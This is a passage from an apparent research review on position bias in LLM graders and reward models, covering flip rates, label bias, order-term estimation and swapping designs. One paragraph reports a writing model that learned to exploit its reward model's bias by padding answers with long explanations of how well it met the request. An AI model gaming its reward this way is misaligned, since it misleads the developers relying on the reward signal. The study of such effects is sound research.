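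These shifts can change which answer wins even when a grader scores each answer separately. The researchers had graders score four responses to each prompt this way, then compared the winner under the usual rubric order with the winner after averaging over ten orders. The winner changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. It changed for 21% to 38% even with GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no preference for a position, so some of the changes probably come from close scores or ties rather than from a consistent position bias.

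### What a summary leaves out

A summary can leave something out, which is a failure of coverage, or include something but get it wrong, which is a failure of faithfulness. Either could mislead a person who relies on a model's summary to oversee other models, but researchers need a different method to detect each.

Guo and Vosoughi shuffled the 40-to-70-word openings of 5, 10 or 20 news articles and asked models to summarise them together. They estimated coverage, meaning how much of each article reached the summary, with BERTScore, which scores two texts by how similar their words are in meaning. They then calculated each position's advantage over the lowest-scoring position, and counted primacy when the first third of the articles had more than 40% of the total advantage.

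With five articles, 5 of the 13 models met the criterion for recency. With 20 articles, none did, but 12 met the criterion for primacy. This is the reverse of the human pattern. However, the criterion measures an effect's shape more than its size, and GPT-4's scores with 20 articles differed from their average by only about 0.02. An inaccurate summary can also get a high BERTScore, since "the court upheld the ban" and "the court lifted the ban" share most of their words.

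News writing makes such results hard to interpret, because journalists usually put the main point first. If a model's summary of one news report draws mostly on the opening, the reason may be that the opening contains the most important information. Guo and Vosoughi avoided this problem by moving whole articles. Each article still began with its own main point, so the content of the first article was no more important than that of the last. Training on news could still have made the models favour the start of any input. Testing that would require models trained with and without news, or at least a comparison with material that puts its conclusions last.

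Researchers can't freely shuffle the parts of a single long record, such as the log of an AI agent's work, without making it incoherent. They could instead put the same important event early, midway or late in otherwise similar records and check whether the summary mentions it. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) gave models the simpler task of describing every topic in a list, and varied the order of the topics. Some models left topics out or changed their order, and a topic's position affected the structure and coherence of the description.

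Faithfulness is harder to measure, partly because researchers often use a language model to do it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, checked such measures against human annotations from eight sets of long summaries. The measures worked well when they had the full source, but their results still depended on the order of the documents. If a summary seems less faithful to the middle of a record, the problem may be in the summary or in the model that checked it. Having people check a sample from each part of the record would help show which.

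### One piece of evidence in ten places

A grader may also have to judge a claim from a list of evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models ten experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. One result strongly supported the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral. The researchers put the supporting result 1st, 4th, 7th or 10th and kept the neutral results in the same order.

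They measured belief in decibans, a logarithmic scale for odds. Each added deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The table compares belief when the strong result came first with the average for the other three positions. The last column shows how far that difference would move a belief of 50%. Ibis0 is a family of models the researchers trained from Qwen3 to give better probabilities. "Thinking" means the model reasoned in writing before it answered.

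| Model | Effect of first place (decibans) | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, thinking | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, non-thinking | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, thinking | −0.27 | 48.4% |

The same evidence had more influence on the first four models when it came first. It had less influence on Claude Opus 5 and the thinking version of Ibis0, and coming first had no clear effect in GPT-5.6-sol. Written reasoning lowered the advantage of coming first by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0, which turned Ibis0's small advantage into a small disadvantage.

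Most of these effects are slight, but they are informative because no other evidence competed with the strong result. Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step model can't explain them. In that model, neutral evidence leaves a belief unchanged, so one strong item should have the same effect wherever it appears. The non-thinking version of Ibis0 fits the recall curve better, since its belief was about as high when the strong result came last as when it came first. But the curve doesn't predict that a model like Claude Opus 5 would give evidence less weight when it comes first than when it comes later.

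### The missing delay test

None of these experiments directly tests whether filler removes a last candidate's advantage. A direct test would put text between the last candidate and the request for a verdict, and record which positions win. Lin and colleagues added irrelevant text to their prompts but reported its effect on accuracy, which could stay the same even if choices moved from one position to another.

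A good test would start with graders that already favour the last candidate, since filler can't remove an advantage that isn't there. Claude Haiku 4.5 would suit pairs of summaries, because it nearly always favoured the second when order affected its verdict. Researchers would put each candidate in every position equally often and compare three prompts: one with no filler, one with filler after the last candidate, and one with the same filler before the first. The third prompt controls for total length. The main explanations predict different results:

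| Source of the last candidate's advantage | Filler after the last candidate | Same filler before the first |
|---|---|---|
| A short-term store | Advantage disappears | No change |
| Drifting context | Advantage shrinks if the filler is long compared with the candidates | Little change |
| Nearness to the verdict | Advantage shrinks as the filler grows | Little change |
| A fixed bonus for last place or its label | No change | No change |

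Either memory or nearness could explain the same result, so the filler's content should vary too. If only distance matters, 500 tokens of random digits should have the same effect as 500 tokens of answers to another question. Janik's results with GPT-J suggest that the content would matter more.

Researchers should also vary whether the request for a comparison comes before the answers or after the filler. If it comes after the filler, the grader can't compare the answers as it reads them, although they are still in its context. If filler has a larger effect in that case than when the request comes first, that would be the best evidence that something like memory-based judgement is involved.

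The change could be small, so researchers would need about 1,500 independent verdicts for each kind of prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the last candidate's share from 60% to 55%. They would need fewer if they used the same pairs for every kind of prompt and verdicts on the same pair tended to agree.

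## Do reward models inherit order effects?

Whether order can affect a reward model's scores depends first on how many responses it reads at a time. A scalar reward model reads one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the usual design, in which a language model reads the question and the response, and an added layer turns its representation of the response's final token into a number. Developers train it on pairs in which a labeller preferred one response, *c*, to another, *r*. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

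−ln σ(score of *c* − score of *r*)

Here σ turns a gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller would prefer *c*. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. The model scores each response alone before the scores are subtracted, so swapping the responses can't change either score.

A generative reward model can also read one response and write down a score, so the order of candidates can't affect it either. But written scores are often coarse, so two responses may tie. *J1* (2025) compares scoring responses one at a time with judging them in pairs, using reward models that reason before they judge and two benchmarks in which one response of each pair is the correct choice. A model that reads both responses must choose correctly in both orders to be counted right, which random guessing would achieve on 25% of pairs.

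| Reward model | Responses read | PPE Correctness: right | PPE Correctness: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner-Llama-8B | Two | 37.3% | 25.7% | 30.3% | 30.5% |
| J1-Llama-8B | Two | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| J1-Llama-70B | Two | 61.2% | 21.9% | 60.0% | 20.6% |
| J1-Llama-8B | One | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |
| J1-Llama-70B | One | 65.0% | 13.7% | 60.0% | 16.6% |

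Reading one response at a time looks better here partly because the test is easier, since a model that reads both responses has to be right in both orders. In a single order, the pairwise J1-Llama-70B was right on 72.9% of the PPE pairs, compared with 65.0% for the version that scored responses separately. Graders in *Tampered ML* also did better when they saw both candidates.

Other reward models that read two responses also struggle to be right in both orders. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B was right in both orders on 54.3% of JudgeBench pairs, and on 55.4% after it was trained as a reward model with ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, which trains the original Qwen3-8B on the verdicts it gives most consistently instead of on human labels, reached 56.9%. Order also affects UniRM, which compares videos. *AesRM* (2026) reports that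 it flipped its verdict on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the most extreme case, RRM-7B. On a test of instruction-following, it was right on 75.8% of pairs in one order and 29.6% in the other, so its verdict must have changed on at least 46% of pairs. Testing only the favourable order would have made it look fairly accurate, but its average across both orders was 52.7%, barely better than guessing.

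The same paper introduces a reward model, Rubric-ARM, whose accuracy varied by only 1.3 points on average across orderings. Similar accuracy in both orders doesn't imply a low flip rate, though, because flips from wrong to right can offset flips from right to wrong. J1-Llama-8B was right on 59.2% of PPE pairs in one order and 58.4% in the other, yet it flipped on more than a third of them.

### Order effects in the labels

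Order can still affect a scalar reward model through its training data, because whoever labelled the pairs saw the responses in some order. An AI labeller may have the same position bias as any other AI grader. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as labellers of summaries. When the order of the two summaries was swapped, the largest model chose the same position again for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In the largest model's case, that position was the first one 94% of the time.

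*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found a bias towards the second response instead. Its AI labellers agreed with people on 63.0% of pairs when the response people preferred came first, and on 69.3% when it came second. If there were no ties, they chose the second response about 53% of the time overall. Newer models differ greatly in how strongly position affects their verdicts. *BayesJudge* fitted a statistical model to each grader's verdicts and found a position effect about 20 times as large for Claude Haiku 4.5 as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

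How much harm a biased labeller does depends on how developers order the responses. Suppose that coming first multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.5, so the first of two equal responses wins 60% of the time. The table shows how often a new system would beat an old one in the resulting labels:

| New system's win rate without the bias | With random order | With the new system always first |
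|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 45% | 45% | 55% |

When the order is random, position bias moves the win rate slightly towards 50% but never reverses the result. A stronger bias moves it further. If coming first multiplied the odds of winning by 10, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 57%, and developers would need several times as many labels to detect the difference.

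If the new system's response is always shown first, the labels can favour it even when it is worse. A scalar reward model does not take the order as input, so it can fit these labels only by rewarding features that distinguish the new system's text, such as tone or formatting. It would then reward the same style in any other model's responses, and its scores would not show that the preference began as an order effect.

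A reward model that reads two responses together can learn directly that the first response tends to win if developers train it on pairs in the order the labeller saw them, even if that order was random. Reshuffling the pairs before training would prevent this. This is a deduction from how the two kinds of model work, not an experimental result.

In the one case that documents the order bias of both labeller and reward model, the reward model did not simply inherit the labeller's bias. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise reward model for creative writing. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs in both orders, and it gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and used its reasoning from both as training examples. The trained reward model favoured the second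 response.

The verdicts in those examples were perfectly balanced, so the new bias must have come from somewhere else, possibly the underlying language model. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, report that a pairwise reward model often has significant position bias simply because it starts from a pretrained language model. But Jia and colleagues had filtered out Claude's inconsistent verdicts, so their result doesn't show what effect unfiltered labels would have had.

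### Human labellers

Human psychology could directly affect a scalar reward model only through human labels. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues released, three to five people compared the two responses in most tasks. Their combined verdict favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, and was evenly balanced in the rest. With about 9,000 tasks, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it came from slight preferences, which favoured Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%.

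Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The labellers may have been more impressed by the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The labellers also rated each response for helpfulness, and they rated Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9%. These ratings don't show which explanation is right, because the labellers could see both responses when rating each one.

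Even if order caused the whole gap, the effect would be small. Response 2 won about 53% of the tasks that had a winner, whereas about 70% of people who tasted two identical wines preferred the first. It would also run in the opposite direction to the wine effect. Labellers can reread both responses before deciding, so they have less reason to rely on memory than the tasters did.

A better measurement would show people the same pairs in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used this design, with 15 pairs of responses to each instruction and the same 15 pairs reversed. People also change their minds for other reasons, so the analysis should compare how often they choose the response shown first in both orders with how often they choose the one shown second in both.

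There is some evidence that inconsistencies in human labels don't average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that in two datasets they leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in a labeller's state during the work could also distort labels, and that the distortion could persist in the trained model. Neither paper isolates the effect of response order, but both make it risky to assume that labelling errors are random.

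### Early and late errors in one response

A reward model that reads a single response could still give its beginning, middle and end unequal weight. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying where an error appeared in a response. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses to 100 instructions at eight lengths each, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers made a worse version of each response by inserting a false statement or harmful text, and a better version by inserting a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place. This produced 7,200 pairs that differed only in the inserted text.

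The researchers tested one scalar reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and one general model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o was least accurate when the error was in the middle, which resembles the curve Liu and colleagues found with documents. Its accuracy also generally fell as responses grew longer. The scalar model showed only the advantage for late text: it identified the better version more often when the error was near the end, and response length made relatively little difference.

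Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model learned to concentrate on the later part of its input because the two texts in each training pair share a question and differ only in the response. That could explain why the model attends to the response more than the question, but not why it would favour the end of the response over its beginning. Another possible explanation is that the model computes its score from the final token, and the theories of influence described earlier predict that the tokens nearest that point have extra influence. They predict the same for the start of the input, but the question is there, so the beginning of the response may get little benefit from either effect.

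No one has directly tested either explanation, and one scalar model is a small sample. If the pattern is common, a response with a mistake in its first paragraph would tend to score higher than the same response with the mistake in its last paragraph. Training would then discourage late mistakes more strongly than early ones. Swapping the order of candidates wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model scores each one separately.

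### From a biased verdict to a trained model

Unlike many other biases in a reward model, position bias is hard for the model being trained to exploit. If longer answers get more reward, the model can learn to write longer answers, but it can't control whether its answer comes first or second. When the order is random, some answers get more reward than they deserve and others get less. This slows learning but doesn't push the model towards any particular kind of answer.

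A scalar reward model is immune to order effects, but it can have more damaging faults. When Jia and colleagues trained a writing model with one, the writing model learned to exploit the reward model's bias by adding long explanations of how well its answer met the request. These explanations were about seven times as long as those from the model trained with a pairwise reward model. The two writing models were also trained with different algorithms, so the reward model may not be the only cause.

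A fixed placement can also be harmless in some training methods. A common one generates a group of answers to the same question and judges each answer by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose every answer in the group comes first in a comparison with the same reference answer, and coming first adds 0.2 to each answer's reward. The group average also rises by 0.2, so every advantage stays the same.

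This no longer works if the reward records only a win or a loss. Jia and colleagues compare each answer with one chosen at random from the same group, and reward it with 1 for a win and −1 otherwise. If the reference answer always had the less favoured position, answers slightly worse than the reference would also win and get the same reward as better ones. The method also discards a question when at least 13 of 16 answers get the same result, so a strong bias would waste data.

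Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each answer with a reference answer in both orders and averaging the two probabilities that the answer is better. If the two are identical and the reward model gives whichever comes first a 60% chance of being better, the answer gets 60% in one order and 40% in the other, for an average of 50%. They still needed this step after training the reward model on both orders. On unfamiliar questions, it was right 74.4% of the time in one order and 70.5% in the other.

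A large language model trained this way scored 52.3 on Xu and colleagues' internal tests, compared with 50.9 for one trained with a conventional scalar reward model. This doesn't show how much the averaging helped, because they changed the reward model and the training algorithm at the same time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* says that randomising the order of responses when collecting rewards reduces position bias in the model being trained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an average score of 55.4 with the paper's reward model, Rubric-ARM, and 52.3 with RM-R1, which is more sensitive to order. But Rubric-ARM was also more accurate, which could explain the whole difference.

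The claim that rubric order harms reward models is also untested so far. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* warns that a reward model trained on its graders' scores would inherit the changes of winner described earlier, but the researchers did not train one.

To measure the effect on a trained model, researchers could train several copies with the same biased reward model and change only the placement of the answers. One copy's answers would always come first, another's would be placed first or second at random, and a third's would get the average reward from both orders. For scalar reward models, researchers could instead vary the order in which labellers see two systems' answers, then check whether the reward model scores the style of the first system higher. The arithmetic above predicts a clear preference when one system always comes first, and almost none when the order is random.

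## What does swapping or shuffling the candidates correct?

If every pair appears in both orders, each answer gets the same help from its position, so a grader's preference for the first answer no longer favours either system. But swapping doesn't make the grader better at judging quality. If position decides most of its verdicts, the averaged result is fair but close to 50%, and a real difference in quality becomes hard to detect.

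### Designs and their costs

The design with the fewest calls puts the candidates in a random order and asks the grader once. With pairs, the usual alternative is to ask twice, once in each order. With longer lists, researchers can rotate the candidates, for example by showing four of them as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each candidate then appears in each position once, which makes the set of orders a Latin square. The most thorough design uses every possible order. The table gives the number of calls each design needs for one question.

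| Design | Calls for *n* candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, one random order | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 1 | 6 | 28 |
| Every pair, both orders | *n*(*n* − 1) | 2 | 12 | 56 |
| Whole list, one random order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole list, rotations | *n* | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Whole list, all permutations | *n*! | 2 | 24 | 40,320 |

Simple rotation puts A before B in three of the four orders above, which matters if a grader judges each candidate against those it has already read. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid this problem, also with four calls. Each candidate still occupies each place once, and comes before every other candidate in exactly two of the four orders.

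Exactly balanced orders don't always improve much on random ones. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, graders scored each text ten times, with the lines of the rubric in balanced orders, random orders or one fixed order. In 10 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset, balanced and random orders did not differ reliably in how well the scores matched human ratings. Balanced orders did better than the fixed order in 8 of the 12, mainly with the most biased graders. Where shuffling helped, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Some of that improvement may come from averaging over different prompts, since a grader at temperature 0 gives nearly the same score each time it sees the fixed order.

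Balancing the order matters more when comparing two systems with a strongly biased grader. Over 100 questions, random order will usually put the new system first between 40 and 60 times. Suppose the systems are equally good and the first answer wins 95% of the time. If the new system comes first 60 times, it will win about 59% of the comparisons. Alternating which system comes first removes this source of error without extra calls to the grader.

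### How much of the signal survives

Let *q* be the better answer's quality advantage and *b* the order term, the grader's preference for the first answer. Suppose the better answer wins with probability σ(*q* + *b*) when it comes first and σ(*q* − *b*) when it comes second, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The table uses *q* = 0.5, and its last two columns compare the number of verdicts needed with the number needed from an unbiased grader.

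| Order term | Better answer wins when first | When second | Average | Verdicts needed, random order | Verdicts needed, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 29 times | 5.8 times |

With an order term of 3, averaging removes the favouritism but leaves the better answer only 2.3 percentage points above 50%, a lead 5.3 times smaller than the 12.2 points it would have with an unbiased grader. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of verdicts, so if each verdict is equally noisy, detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about 28 (5.3²) times as many verdicts.

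The noise per verdict also affects how many times more verdicts the biased grader requires than the unbiased one, and it depends on the design. With random order, a verdict has a variance of 0.249, slightly more than the unbiased grader's 0.235, which raises the multiple from 28 to 29. With both orders, only the variation within each order counts. This variation is small because the grader is predictable within each order, with a variance of 0.028 when the better answer comes first and 0.070 when it comes second. The average, 0.049, lowers the multiple to 5.8. An evaluator would need about 63 verdicts from an unbiased grader to put the better answer's win rate two standard errors above 50%, compared with about 1,840 from the biased grader with random order or 364 with both orders.

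The saving comes from balancing the order. Under these assumptions, judging 364 different pairs once each, with the better system first in exactly half of them, would work just as well as judging each pair in both orders. An evaluator who has already randomised the order can get most of the saving by calculating a win rate for each order separately and averaging the two.

An order term of 3 is extreme. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated order terms from −2.40 to 1.74 for 15 graders, where a negative value favours the second answer. At a strength of 2.4, the multiples fall to about 10 for random order and 3.4 for both orders.

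The calculation also assumes that there are no ties, that every pair has the same quality advantage and order term, and that errors are independent. The last assumption fails badly if the verdicts are reruns of the same few pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran 80 comparisons ten times in each order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of them in each order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 82% in one order and 76% in the other. Ten verdicts on one pair can therefore provide little more evidence than one verdict about which system is better overall, so evaluators should spread their calls over many questions.

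### When the two orders disagree

When a grader flips, it picks a different winner in each order, so the evaluator needs a rule for turning the two verdicts into one result. If the grader with an order term of 3 judges 1,000 pairs in both orders, it should pick the better answer twice in about 74 pairs, pick the worse answer twice in about 27, and flip on the other 899. The table shows what happens to the flipped pairs under different rules, assuming that any third call has an independent error.

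| Rule for a flipped pair | Share won by the better answer |
|---|---|
| Average the verdicts, or count a tie as half a win | 52% |
| Discard the pair | 73% of the 101 pairs that remain |
| Third call, in random order | 54% |
| Third call, always with the better answer first | 95% |
| Third call, always with the better answer second | 14% |
| Third call to an unbiased grader | 63% |

When swapping the candidates changes the verdict, a third call to the same grader adds little if the order is random and brings back the original bias if the order is fixed. Sending these pairs to a person or a better grader helps more, but with a grader this biased, that means sending 90% of all pairs.

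Discarding flipped pairs overstates how often the grader favours the better answer. In this model, the better answer wins 73% of the remaining pairs whatever the size of the order term, because the bonus for first place cancels out when an answer has to win in both positions. An unbiased grader would favour the better answer in only 62% of single verdicts. The 73% is higher because it counts only pairs in which the same answer won both times. In real data the problem is worse, since close pairs flip most often and discarding them leaves the easy ones.

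Averaging is the more common choice. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, averages the outcomes of the two orders and counts a tie as half a win. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) has graders compare every pair of candidate responses in both orders. A response earns one point for each pair it wins in both orders and half a point for each pair whose winner changes with the order. The response with the most points is selected.

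Calling a flipped pair a tie gives the same total as averaging the results from the two orders if a tie is worth half a win, but not if the tie has to match a label. Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested the tie rule on five graders. On MT-Bench, where the human labels include some ties, agreement with those labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better, agreement fell for all five graders, and GPT-4o's dropped from 73.4% to 62.3%. Every tie counts as wrong there, so a grader that is right in only one order gets no credit. Half credit for ties would remove most of that penalty, so the drop comes more from the scoring than from the swapping.

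Whatever the rule, the number of flips and their direction are worth recording. pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to a software package for comparing pieces of writing, reports results for all 190 pairs of 20 samples, each judged in both orders. With one prompt, GPT-5.1 without reasoning kept the same winner in 92.6% of pairs and chose the sample shown first 47.4% of the time. The guide reports no statistically significant position bias (*p* = 0.33).

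Those percentages imply that 14 pairs flipped, 12 towards the second slot and 2 towards the first. If flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The guide's test misses the bias because it treats all 380 verdicts as independent, although only the flipped pairs show which slot is favoured.

### Estimating the order effect

A statistical model can estimate the order effect instead of cancelling it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank items from pairwise comparisons, gives each item a score. If one item beats another with probability *p*, the difference between their scores is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended the model with a term for the order within each pair.

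In the running example, the better answer's log-odds are 3.5 when it comes first and −2.5 when it comes second. Half their sum is the quality advantage, 0.5, and half their difference is the order term, 3. Averaging the log-odds therefore corrects the 52% to 62%.

This restores the size of the preference but not the lost precision. For a pair judged equally often in both orders, estimating *q* from the log-odds takes the same multiple of verdicts as before:

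(1 + cosh *q* cosh *b*)/(1 + cosh *q*)

where cosh *x* = (*e*ˣ + *e*⁻ˣ)/2. For *q* = 0.5 and *b* = 3, this is again 5.8. A verdict that depends almost entirely on position contains little information about quality, however sophisticated the analysis.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits many graders at once, giving each grader its own order term and its own score for every system. The method estimates what the graders' scores have in common, then uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust that shared pattern towards human preferences. The researchers tested it on more than 410,000 verdicts they collected from 21 graders, with the candidates in both orders, on three datasets with human labels.

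The method doesn't need every pair in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the quality differences and leaves three times the order term. But if every comparison puts a new system first against an old one, more data can't separate a preference for new systems from a preference for first place.

DIAL's order terms helped most when the orders were unbalanced. One test used the five most order-sensitive graders and kept only 5% of the swapped verdicts. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL stayed stable on all three datasets. In simulations with 20,000 verdicts, DIAL's typical error in the order term was 0.04, versus 0.68 for methods that assumed no order effect.

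The order term adds less when every pair is judged in both orders. Cai and colleagues prove that, in their model, averaging the win probabilities over the two orders always favours the same answer as the fitted scores. However, averaging distorts the size of the preference. With an order term of 3, it turns a quality gap of 1.5 into log-odds of 0.35, and a gap of 3 into 1.09. Doubling the gap more than triples the result, so averaged win rates don't fit exactly on a single scale of scores. The distortion is slight when order effects are small.

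*BayesJudge* combines graders' verdicts in both orders with human labels and updates its estimates as each comparison arrives. It estimates the strength of preference and the chance of a tie for each pair, the effect of order on each grader, and the typical labelling errors of each human rater. In a simulation with one unbiased and one strongly biased grader, leaving out the order effect made the model's predictions worse, lowering the probability it gave to new labels by a factor of about 1.7. The size of this difference depends on how biased the simulated grader was.

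On real summaries, adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to the human labels raised *BayesJudge*'s accuracy at predicting an expert's label from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered its accuracy at predicting a crowdworker's label from 68.9% to 42.3%. Even after a correction for order, a grader's verdicts may fit one group's standards and not another's.

*BayesJudge* also shows why graders should be allowed to declare ties. If a grader that must pick a winner picks A 60% of the time, A may be better in 60% of comparisons and B in 40%. The same result could also arise if A is better in only 30%, B is better in 20%, and the other half are ties that the grader had to break.

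Order is an unusually easy bias to estimate because the same answer can appear in both places. Xu and colleagues prove that a preference for elaborate answers can't be estimated this way when each answer exists in only one version, because any extra wins could come from the answer's style or its quality. Making 26 times as many comparisons added no information about which. To separate the two, they had to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Swapping didn't help with this bias either. On graders that favoured elaborate answers, a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best five answers, the same as counting wins without the vote.

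### When the order effect changes with quality

DIAL and *BayesJudge* both give each grader one constant order term. But GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two excellent resumes and the second of two weak ones, as described earlier. If its order term were 3 for excellent pairs and −3 for weak pairs, a constant fitted to equal numbers of each would be near zero and correct almost nothing.

If each pair appears equally often in both orders, the average of its two log-odds gives the quality advantage, whatever that pair's order effect is. But if each pair appears in only one order, the model's estimates of answer quality include the order effect.

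Cai and colleagues simulated a milder version of the problem, in which the order term varied randomly between pairs. When its standard deviation rose from 0 to 1, agreement between the estimated and true rankings (Kendall's τ) fell only from about 0.98 to 0.93. But this variation was unrelated to quality and averaged out for each grader. A model whose order term depended on the pair's average quality would fit GPT-4o-mini's behaviour better.

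The hardest case is an order effect whose size depends on which answer comes first. Suppose the better answer has an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds and gains only 0.2 from first place, while the worse answer gains 2. The better answer's log-odds are then 0.7 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes second, so the worse answer wins 57% of verdicts on average. The two orders give only two log-odds, which aren't enough to determine the better answer's advantage and each answer's gain from first place. More verdicts on the same pair can't reveal the mistake, but testing the grader on pairs where the better answer is known, such as the research designs with planted flaws, can.

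### Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature

Yin and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor randomising can reliably correct order effects. Randomising only changes which option benefits, and averaging gives both options the same score if the grader always picks the first. They propose sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature, the same method they used to detect fragile preferences.

The claim holds for a single pair at temperature 0. A manager choosing between two job applicants learns nothing from a grader that picks whoever comes first. But the claim is too strong for a comparison of two systems over many questions, because some pairs of answers will differ by more than the order effect and keep the same winner after the swap. The proposed remedy also averages over orders. The higher temperature helps because the grader's choices then vary between runs, so the average can show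 how often it prefers each candidate.

If the verdict is a single word, a temperature of *T* divides its log-odds by *T*. For the grader with an order term of 3 and a quality advantage of 0.5, this gives:

| Temperature | Better answer wins when first | When second | Average | Verdicts for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% | 1,809 |
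| 1 | 97.1% | 7.6% | 52.3% | 364 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 22.3% | 53.7% | 430 |

A higher temperature weakens the effect of position but also makes each verdict more random. The best setting in this example is about 1.3, where 330 verdicts are enough. That many may be practical for one important decision, but not for every pair in a large benchmark, where it would be better to use the same calls on more questions. Repeated sampling also can't correct a grader that misreads the answers.

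*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a limited test of whether a higher temperature harms accuracy. A grader scored each of 30 responses on its own, five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the correct levels stayed at about 0.88 because averaging removed the extra noise. The higher temperature brought no benefit, perhaps because there was no competing answer and so no order effect to overcome.

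Yin and colleagues also suggest using the bias as a clue to quality, since a strong preference for the first position may mean that both options are good. An evaluator would have to calibrate this for each grader, because the graders they tested switched their preferred position at different levels of quality.

If a developer provides the probability of each possible verdict, one call in each order can replace hundreds of samples. The evaluator can convert the two probabilities to log-odds and average them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that weighting the possible verdicts by their probabilities was more accurate than taking the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases, though it didn't test this correction for order. With this weighting, graders usually did better when they answered directly than when they reasoned in writing first. One likely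 reason is that written reasoning commits a model to an answer before it reaches the verdict, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and hides how close the decision was.

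## Can a grader be made less sensitive to order?

Judging every pair in both orders makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't make the grader less biased. If the bias is strong, most of the verdicts are still wasted because they change when the order is swapped. Developers have tried to make graders less sensitive to order by changing the prompt, the task, the training and the way the model reads its input.

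### Instructions and wording

The cheapest remedy is to tell the grader to ignore order, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises. This adds only a few tokens to each call. The guide to the pairwiseLLM package reports tests of 11 models with five prompts, all of which include a warning about order. One tells the model to shuffle the samples mentally, and another includes a note that neither position indicates quality.

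Every model still changed its winner on some pairs with every prompt. Averaged over the models, the flip rate was between 10.6% and 13.0%, depending on the prompt. Because no prompt left the warning out, the results can't show whether it helped. They do show that the same wording can suit one model and not another. The table gives flip rates for four models without a separate reasoning mode:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-235B |
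|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for each sample, then decide | 6.3% | 7.9% | 11.1% | 17.9% |
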